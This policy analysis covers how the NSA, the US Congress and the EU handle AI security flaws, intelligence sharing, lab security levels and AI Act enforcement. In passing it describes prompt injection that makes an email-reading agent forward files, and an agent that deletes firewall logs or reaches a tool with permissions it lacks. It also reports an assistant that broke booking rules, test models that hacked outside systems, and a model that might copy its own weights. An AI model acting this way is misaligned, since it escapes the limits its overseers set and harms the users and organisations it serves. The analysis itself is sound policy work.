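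The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow, and whether the maker would fix it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, including whether an agency could get the same information another way. It also considers how American companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

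Besides staying silent or fully disclosing a flaw, the board can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing it, or secretly inform allied governments.

The charter exempts some flaws from review because of agreements with partners or because they are part of sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex, and most board members learn only how many flaws each agency has exempted. The exemption for partner agreements could cover flaws found in unreleased AI models, since developers lend these models under confidentiality terms. This would do little harm if the agency told the developer about the flaw directly, but nobody on the board would argue for telling a rival whose model had the same flaw.

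Each year the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Only a short appendix is unclassified. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* still appears to be the latest public one. It lists 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Ten were cases reconsidered from earlier years, so the yearly review does seem to change some decisions.

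But the 39 disclosed flaws could be nearly all the flaws that agencies found or a small fraction of them, because the number they kept is secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also reported that it is unknown how many of the disclosed flaws makers patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The NSA could easily end up not knowing whether developers act on its AI guidance, since section 704 doesn't require anyone to follow up.

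### Whether the process fits AI

A jailbreak probably doesn't qualify for review. The charter covers weaknesses that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it excludes misuse of a product's available features. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin doesn't steal data or break a computer. A prompt injection that sends a user's passwords to a stranger fits the definition much better. A dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, isn't a flaw, though the developer would want to know about it.

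The NSA's conflict of interest also varies with the type of finding. The agency has little use for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, because it can consult experts and may be able to test a version of the model without safeguards. It has more use for a prompt injection. If a foreign official lets an AI agent read incoming mail, a crafted message might make the agent forward the official's files. The NSA would then have the same reason to keep the attack secret as it had with the Windows flaw. The agency is therefore probably most likely to withhold findings about attacks on a model's users, which developers usually fix quickly.

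Disclosing a flaw normally improves security because the maker issues a patch. This benefit is less certain for jailbreaks, since the UK AISI kept finding new ones after OpenAI's repairs, and for published weights, which nobody can patch. But a fix to a model on the developer's own servers protects every customer at once, whereas Microsoft had to wait for hospitals to install its patch.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the board would have to decide whom to tell. Each recipient increases the risk of a leak, but leaving out an affected company exposes its customers. The hardest case would be an attack that works on a Chinese model. The NSA might want to keep the attack for spying, but American companies use Chinese models too, as Hugging Face did in July.

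Before the Senate bill, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the people who find them, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. The proposal is about outside researchers, but the NSA could use the same system to notify several companies at once. The NSA would still need a rule for deciding which findings to share.

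In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that AI will discover so many flaws that the government must change its process for keeping flaws for offensive use. Daniel oversaw that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. A board that discusses flaws one at a time could manage dozens a year but would struggle with thousands. AI weaknesses would add to the load, because a small change in wording can turn one jailbreak into many. The board would do better to review each class of attack as a whole.

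### The review in section 710

Section 710 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would give the NSA Director 90 days to evaluate whether the existing process can handle AI weaknesses and to report to the intelligence committees. The report would also have to cover whether reviewing these weaknesses would produce too many notices to developers and, if so, how to manage them.

The bill's definition is broader than the charter's. It covers poisoning, theft of models and attacks on a model's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", which should include most jailbreaks. But it only covers weaknesses that a "third party" could exploit "without authorization". A developer's lawyer might argue that a paying customer who jailbreaks a model is not a third party. The drafters probably didn't intend that reading, and could rule it out by adding the word "user".

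If the Director finds that the existing process is inadequate and that AI weaknesses deserve review in the public interest, the NSA must set up a suitable process within 30 days. The Director alone makes both judgements. The bill requires consultation with the heads of the CIA and the FBI, which may also want to keep flaws secret, but not with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. It is odd to let the NSA decide whether a check on the NSA should cover a new kind of flaw. The Director could consult others voluntarily, but requiring consultation with CAISI would add almost no burden.

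The Director must separately brief the committees on whether the rapid discovery of software flaws by outsiders using AI "materially alters the equity of disclosure". In other words, a secret flaw is worth less if a rival will soon find it too. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret collection within a year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw is still secret after three years is

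0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943 ≈ 84%

If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery to a hypothetical 50%, the chance that nobody else finds a flaw within three years would fall to 12.5%. An agency that kept the flaw would then mostly be leaving its own country exposed to something its rivals already know. A higher rate would generally favour disclosure, although an agency might still keep a flaw for a few weeks to finish an operation.

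### Making secret information usable

Larkfield, the imagined developer, never learned why it should filter requests about industrial controllers, because the reason came from intercepted messages. Analysts can handle such a case by writing a report with a tear line, which separates the secret part from a summary they can release. They describe the intercepts above the line, and the developer receives only the summary below it, where they might write just that foreign hackers are interested in those controllers.

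Downgrading goes further, because analysts rewrite the whole report at a lower classification level and remove anything that could identify the source. NNSA did something similar when it prepared its list of nuclear warning signs at a level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Both methods lose detail, and a summary can become too vague for an engineer to act on. An engineer warned only about "industrial equipment", for example, would not know which requests to filter.

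A developer can instead employ people with security clearances, who can hear the secret part. Getting a clearance takes time, and cleared employees generally can't explain the secret to colleagues who lack one. An engineer might therefore have to build a filter from a colleague's instructions without knowing the secret behind them. A one-time briefing, or read-in, is useful in an emergency, but it does little to help a developer through weeks of adjustments unless officials keep answering questions.

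Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would test these methods in a three-year pilot programme run by the AISC. The pilot would share intelligence about foreign efforts to misuse, copy or sabotage AI systems. The NSA could brief companies individually or together, and it would have to write procedures for making intelligence usable. The bill's examples include tear lines, classified annexes and cleared company staff.

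Only developers that provide AI services to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency could join, and the Director may also set criteria such as good cybersecurity and the ability to protect secrets. A start-up without government customers would be left out even if foreign spies were targeting it. A large developer might also be left out if it lost its defence and intelligence work in a dispute with the administration. The bill forbids the Director to exclude a company over its political views or to choose participants in a way that gives one a competitive advantage over another, but these rules don't make a company eligible if it doesn't provide AI services to those agencies.

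The definition also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", an awkward term for a company. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report describes the pilot as being for frontier AI developers, so the drafters presumably meant American companies.

Participants could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and could not pass it to outsiders without permission. A developer that pays another firm to run its filters might therefore be unable to tell that firm why a filter needs changing.

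Section 701 also bars the pilot from establishing "standards, requirements, or best practices governing artificial intelligence development or deployment". This ban covers only mechanisms set up under section 701, so it mostly does not conflict with section 704, under which the same center would share guidance on protecting models. For example, the NSA could use the pilot to tell a developer that a foreign service is interested in a controller, and use section 704 to recommend a filter.

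In practice, the government should send the warning and the recommendation together, so that the developer doesn't have to guess at a remedy and is less likely to see the recommendation as an overreaction. The NSA could send both to the same cleared employee, but only if it had tested a model in the test-bed and the developer belonged to the pilot. If the bar made officials nervous about giving any advice in a pilot briefing, the developer would lose the frequent exchanges between engineers that worked well for CAISI and the UK AISI. Congress could prevent this by stating that the bar doesn't cover optional advice about a specific threat.

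The pilot's final report is due 90 days before the pilot ends. It must assess how well the sharing worked and how many took part, but it doesn't have to cover whether developers changed anything as a result.

### Protection for what companies tell the government

Companies also have to share information with the government, and a company that reports a weakness may worry about journalists, regulators and lawsuits. Section 701 would exempt what it shares under the pilot from federal and state public records laws, and sharing would not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. The section wouldn't protect the company from lawsuits or stop a regulator that obtains the information from using it. Obernolte's CAISI bill would give companies more protection from regulators. Section 704 has no disclosure exemption of its own, so a developer that lends a model would have to rely on general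 exemptions for classified information and trade secrets.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers broader protection for companies that share signs of cyberattacks or details of software weaknesses. It exempts the information from public records requests, limits how regulators can use it and shields companies from lawsuits over the sharing. But a company that shares with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get the lawsuit protection, so a report sent straight to the NSA would usually not qualify. The act also defines threats in terms of harm to information and computer systems, so it might not cover a report that a model had explained how to build a weapon.

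The act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and, in early 2026, extended it to 30 September 2026. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected, but protection for anything shared after 30 September 2026 depends on another renewal. Lawyers who have to check whether the act is still in force are likely to advise a company to wait before sharing, which is a problem if the weakness is urgent.

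### The dispute over AI and encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so there was little reason to keep them secret.

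Later discoveries were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had already reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

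Three days earlier, the NSA had advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Officials again said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

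The advisory worked like the lower half of a report with a tear line, since readers learned what to do but not what the companies had found. Some companies learned more, including the internet company Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had received a briefing but couldn't yet give all the details. A bank without such a briefing could start replacing its encryption but would find it hard to judge how long it had to finish.

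It is less clear what the NSA asked the labs to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the agency had asked the two labs to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every lab had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The labs' joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. These accounts could be consistent if the NSA asked for tighter control of one kind of research and doesn't regard that as slowing AI.

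The Vulnerabilities Equities Process was poorly suited to this case because its steps are designed for flaws that agencies discover. The companies found these flaws and could have published them without permission from the process's review board. The charter does provide for flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to go to the NSA, which then submits them for review. There is no public sign that the board reviewed the companies' findings.

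The NSA had a reason to keep the weaknesses secret, because weak encryption helps it read foreign messages, so its public warning is some evidence that it put defence first. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. But at least two labs had found weaknesses independently, so the NSA could not count on keeping them to itself. Its decision is therefore only weak evidence of what it would do with a flaw that nobody else knew about.

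VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models or date the decisions, so some of these decisions may be the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. If others came later, the government's private requests have more force than the voluntary framework suggests.

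The case for pausing the research depends on how a rival would get the same results. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If theft is the main danger, restricting access and improving security would remove much of it without stopping the research, though each new result would add to what could be stolen. If rivals are close to finding the encryption weaknesses themselves, a pause would mainly leave defenders less time to replace their encryption.

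## General security guidance and how far companies followed it

Most government advice on AI security is as general as the encryption advice the NSA gave to every operator of national security systems, regardless of their equipment. General advice can reach developers that have never given the government access to a model, but it leaves more work to the reader. When CAISI showed OpenAI a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's engineers could repeat the attack and check whether their fix stopped it. An engineer who reads that AI agents need strong access controls has to work out which controls the product lacks and how strong they need to be.

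Some public advice draws on specific cases. The September advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI described how those copying models avoided detection. The copiers sent requests through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. Any developer could look for these patterns in its own traffic, but publishing them also showed the copiers which methods the agencies had noticed.

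### The guidance that Congress ordered in 2025

Section 6601 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law in December 2025, requires the AISC, as one of its statutory functions, to provide "security guidance" on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. A separate House bill, H.R. 3919, would have the center write an "AI Security Playbook" with much the same aim, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

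To write it, the NSA Director must identify:

- weaknesses in advanced AI, particularly those that make it hard to protect from theft or sabotage by hostile states
- the parts of AI development and its supply chain that would help such a state make progress, or tamper with AI systems, if it got access to them
- ways to prevent, detect and recover from those states' cyberattacks.

The second item may be the most useful to a developer deciding where to spend its security budget. A foreign intelligence service might want the weights, but it might get almost as much from the training code or the notes on failed experiments, and the NSA is well placed to know which of these the service is looking for.

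Section 6601 doesn't mention misuse, so the guidance doesn't have to address jailbreaks that help foreign hackers. The NSA also doesn't have to test any models before writing the guidance. It may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may give them computing power. Section 704 of the Senate bill would add advice on misuse and advice based on tests.

The Director must publish the guidance for government agencies, research bodies and companies, but decides which of them should receive it and whether to classify it. Publishing a classified version presumably means sending it to people with security clearances, so a small developer with no cleared staff might never see it.

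Congress set no deadline for the guidance, although another section of the act gave intelligence officials 60 days to write initial rules for removing the DeepSeek app from their systems. No public version appears to have come out by early December 2026, about a year after the act became law, and the NSA's page about the center doesn't mention the guidance. A classified version may exist.

The NSA's reorganisation may have slowed the work. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported in September that the agency's head had allowed 30 days for the change, and that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AISC, was unclear. Whatever the cause, the apparent delay is a bad sign for section 704, which would give the same agency another writing task with no deadline.

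### Advice on AI agents from six agencies

Six agencies from five countries published their own general guidance on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for organisations that build, sell or use AI agents. Agents use a model to plan and then act, for example by sending emails or changing files. The NSA and CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian agency and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

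One recommendation is to isolate agents "into enclaves with no write access to logs". An enclave is a closed-off part of a computer system, and a log is a record of the system's activity. Elsewhere, the guidance describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent install software updates and change files almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence the company might need to investigate an attack. If a separate program kept the logs and the agent had no permission to alter them, it could still apply the patch but couldn't delete the logs.

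This recommendation is specific enough to test, because an engineer can order the agent to delete a log entry and see what happens. But a company can't learn from the recommendation which of its agents break the rule today, or whether an agent has a hidden way around it, such as calling a tool that has the permission the agent lacks. Someone has to examine the actual product to find such a workaround.

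Other recommendations are much looser. One is to train staff "to build AI literacy", which a company could claim to have done after one afternoon of training.

Many organisations will probably ignore the most restrictive advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a strategy in which even the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, aims for an "AI-first" fighting force and treats moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy came out before the guidance and covers more than agents, but a department willing to accept imperfect alignment for speed is unlikely to keep agents away from sensitive work.

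In August, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded by reminding people about its guidance, which had warned that agents may take such shortcuts. This single incident doesn't show how many organisations follow the guidance, and there seems to be no public count.

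### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Researchers have measured compliance more carefully for the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Because the companies made these promises in public, one would expect them to do better on the commitments than on ordinary agency guidance, which they never promised to follow.

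*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76% of them, then settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording, which makes it hard to judge, for example, what a company must do to "protect children".

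The average score was 53%. The table shows the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, which were also the six highest scorers, and Apple, which came last.

| Company | All commitments | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |

The average score for protecting model weights was very low, at 17% according to the study's summary and 23% according to its detailed results. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, for describing its cybersecurity practices, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. The averages differ because the summary lists Palantir among the companies with no points, for a total of 8 out of 48, while the detailed table gives Palantir all three, for a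 total of 11.

The score for protecting model weights is low partly because several of the companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. The study gave them no credit for this. On another commitment, to mark AI-made images and audio, it generally gave full credit to companies without models that produce them, which helped push the average to 92%. The six Frontier Model Forum members scored 8 out of 18, or 44%, on protecting weights, including a zero for Meta, which was publishing the weights of its main models anyway.

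A more serious limitation is that the study measures what companies disclose about their security rather than the security itself. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines and watches closely for insider threats would score 0% for protecting weights if it published nothing about these measures. Another could score 100% by describing measures that it never finished installing. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits but not on their security, and a detailed account of security can help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

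The score of 53% therefore means that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke nearly half their promises. The study also can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway.

Letting companies judge their own compliance isn't a good alternative. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing facts about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". That is true if adopting a commitment means signing it, but Wang and colleagues could not confirm that any company, including OpenAI, had met all of them.

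The study credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements with the body that became CAISI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements in May 2026, so a new study would probably credit four companies. The new agreements are progress, though they came almost three years after the first promises and under a different president.

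### RAND's security levels and what companies claim

The attackers a company could stop are a better measure of its security than the number of documents it has published. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels for model weights. A company at a given level could probably stop the attackers listed for that level and all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers |
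|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

The attacker may be the same foreign agency at levels 4 and 5. At level 5 it wants the weights more, so it will commit more money and time and take more risk to get them. A developer could need a higher level just because its new model is more valuable than its last.

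Companies do not yet seem to claim that they have reached Level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there, covering hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting. *Beyond corporate promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China could currently steal the most advanced American models, and that even developing the option to protect some model weights from states could take years.

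Companies have made more modest claims. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3, meant to stop most thieves, including organised criminals. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company, so the claim was close to RAND's level 3 but weaker on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities, which is not a claim to have reached them. Both companies may have improved their security since then.

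The NSA now warns about the attackers that Anthropic excluded. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a December 2026 statement in which the agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people". The agency was defending its work with the labs at the time and gave no number of attempts or thefts, but few organisations are better placed to know about such targeting.

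Other public evidence from 2026 is indirect. Anthropic's models hacked into three companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. These incidents involved models reaching outside systems, not thieves breaking in, and testers sometimes give models internet access on purpose. They are still a little worrying for weight security, because a gap that lets a model send data out might let a thief do the same. The distillation campaigns did not involve stealing weights, so even level 5 would not have stopped them.

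A developer has a commercial reason to protect its weights only to the extent that it would bear the losses from a theft. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it to attack power grids, other people bear most of the damage. Level 5 would also be expensive and would slow research, so a company that paid for it alone could fall behind its rivals. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should therefore stop treating lab security as "a private business decision". Companies may well follow guidance as far as level 3, which protects them from criminals, but are much less likely to follow it to level 5.

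The government could also help developers with security directly, as well as issuing guidance. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and data centres, and help detect threats at those that volunteer.

Outsiders would still need a way to check a company's security without exposing it. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could try to steal a dummy file of weights, then publish only the level of attacker they imitated and whether they succeeded. A company could then get credit for good security while keeping its methods secret. Private auditors could run this test at the lower levels, but a realistic test of level 5 would need a team that can attack like a major intelligence agency. The NSA is one of the few organisations that could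 supply one.

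## The European Union's binding security duties for the most capable models

A government can require strong security where developers have too little commercial reason to pay for it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American companies.

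### The models and the duties

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from abilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced models.

Ability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a rough substitute. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

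6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just under the threshold. The experts who drafted the EU's security code assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update it.

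Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that regulates these models
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* quotes the law.

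Article 15 is a separate rule that requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

### What counts as adequate security

Article 55 doesn't explain what "adequate" means. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. The security rules in its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begin by having each developer define a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers the developer intends to stop.

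The goal must cover outside criminals and insiders. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. Insiders include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to another machine.

The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors". The NSA's December warning about foreign intelligence services makes it harder for a developer to argue that it doesn't expect an attack by a foreign state. An American warning with no legal force could therefore raise the level of security that European law requires. I know of no case that has tested this.

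The Code then lists measures, including these.

| Danger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Forgotten copies of the weights | A register of every device and location that holds them |
| Copying to an outside device | Access controls, with an alert if someone makes a copy |
| Theft from storage or during transfer | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Theft through software that can read the weights | Security reviews of the software and limits on its output |
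| A dishonest employee | Background checks, restricted access and periodic integrity tests |
| A model that copies itself | A sandbox, which isolates the model from other systems |

Output limits slow down the theft of a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the software could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy the whole model that way. The Code lets each developer set the limit.

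A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. This is much more demanding than the agencies' guidance on AI agents, which a company can disregard without telling anyone.

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But publishing one strong open-weight model could exempt many closed models at once, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers a closed model that is weaker overall than the open one but better at hacking.

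The Code also covers misuse. It names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Section 704 of the Senate bill leaves out loss of control and manipulation.

Safeguards against misuse must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, but the Code doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand. The developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model stays within them. Under the Code, OpenAI, a signatory, would still have decided for itself whether to release GPT-5.6 while the UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. But a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification, which the Office can challenge, while the public gets at most a summary.

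### Outside evaluators

The Act lets developers use either their own testers or independent ones, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. The Code is stricter and requires a signatory to bring in qualified outside evaluators, who don't depend on it financially, before release. The signatory can skip this step if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

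The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is about as long as the maximum of 30 calendar days under Executive Order 14409. Evaluators should also get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, as CAISI often does.

Signatories must also offer outside evaluators free access after release, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. A developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. Section 704 sets no such period, so findings could be published too early or delayed indefinitely. The Code's deadline handles both problems better, and Congress could easily copy it.

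### Why companies sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with Article 55 either way. A developer that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to *Article 55*. The Code makes it easier for signatories to prove compliance but doesn't guarantee that they have complied. The European Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on whether they follow the Code.

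Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This gives a developer a reason to sign even if it expects to meet the underlying duty another way. Under section 704, by contrast, a developer that doesn't participate loses the NSA's advice but doesn't have to prove anything.

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to any company that offers a covered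 model in the EU.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is partly true, since extra scrutiny is a form of pressure. But this pressure comes from a published law with known penalties, whereas an American developer has to guess what the US government might do if the developer ignores its request.

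### Enforcement powers and fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to act in three main ways:

1. Demand documents and information.
2. Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to the source code.
3. Require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office can talk to the developer before using the second or third power. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. A company's promise to fix a jailbreak could therefore become enforceable, unlike the promises companies made to the Biden White House.

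The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

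Refusing an information request can also lead to a fine. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 of the Act appears to apply the 3% maximum to these refusals too.

For a large developer, the power to remove a model from the market may matter more than the fine. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. If a company made a fifth of its sales in the EU and had to withdraw its only product there, its lost sales would exceed that fine after about 55 days. It would also lose future sales to any customers who didn't come back.

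The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, did not delay any of these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The first four months of enforcement

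The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. It had been holding them with developers for a year and planned to continue, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for the developers of the most capable models.

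The questions became more urgent over the summer, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models hacked three companies' systems. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may be about the timing.

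*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. It had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. CAISI could have asked the same questions, but unlike the Commission, it could not have fined a company for refusing to answer.

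*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. There is no public sign that the Commission has fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

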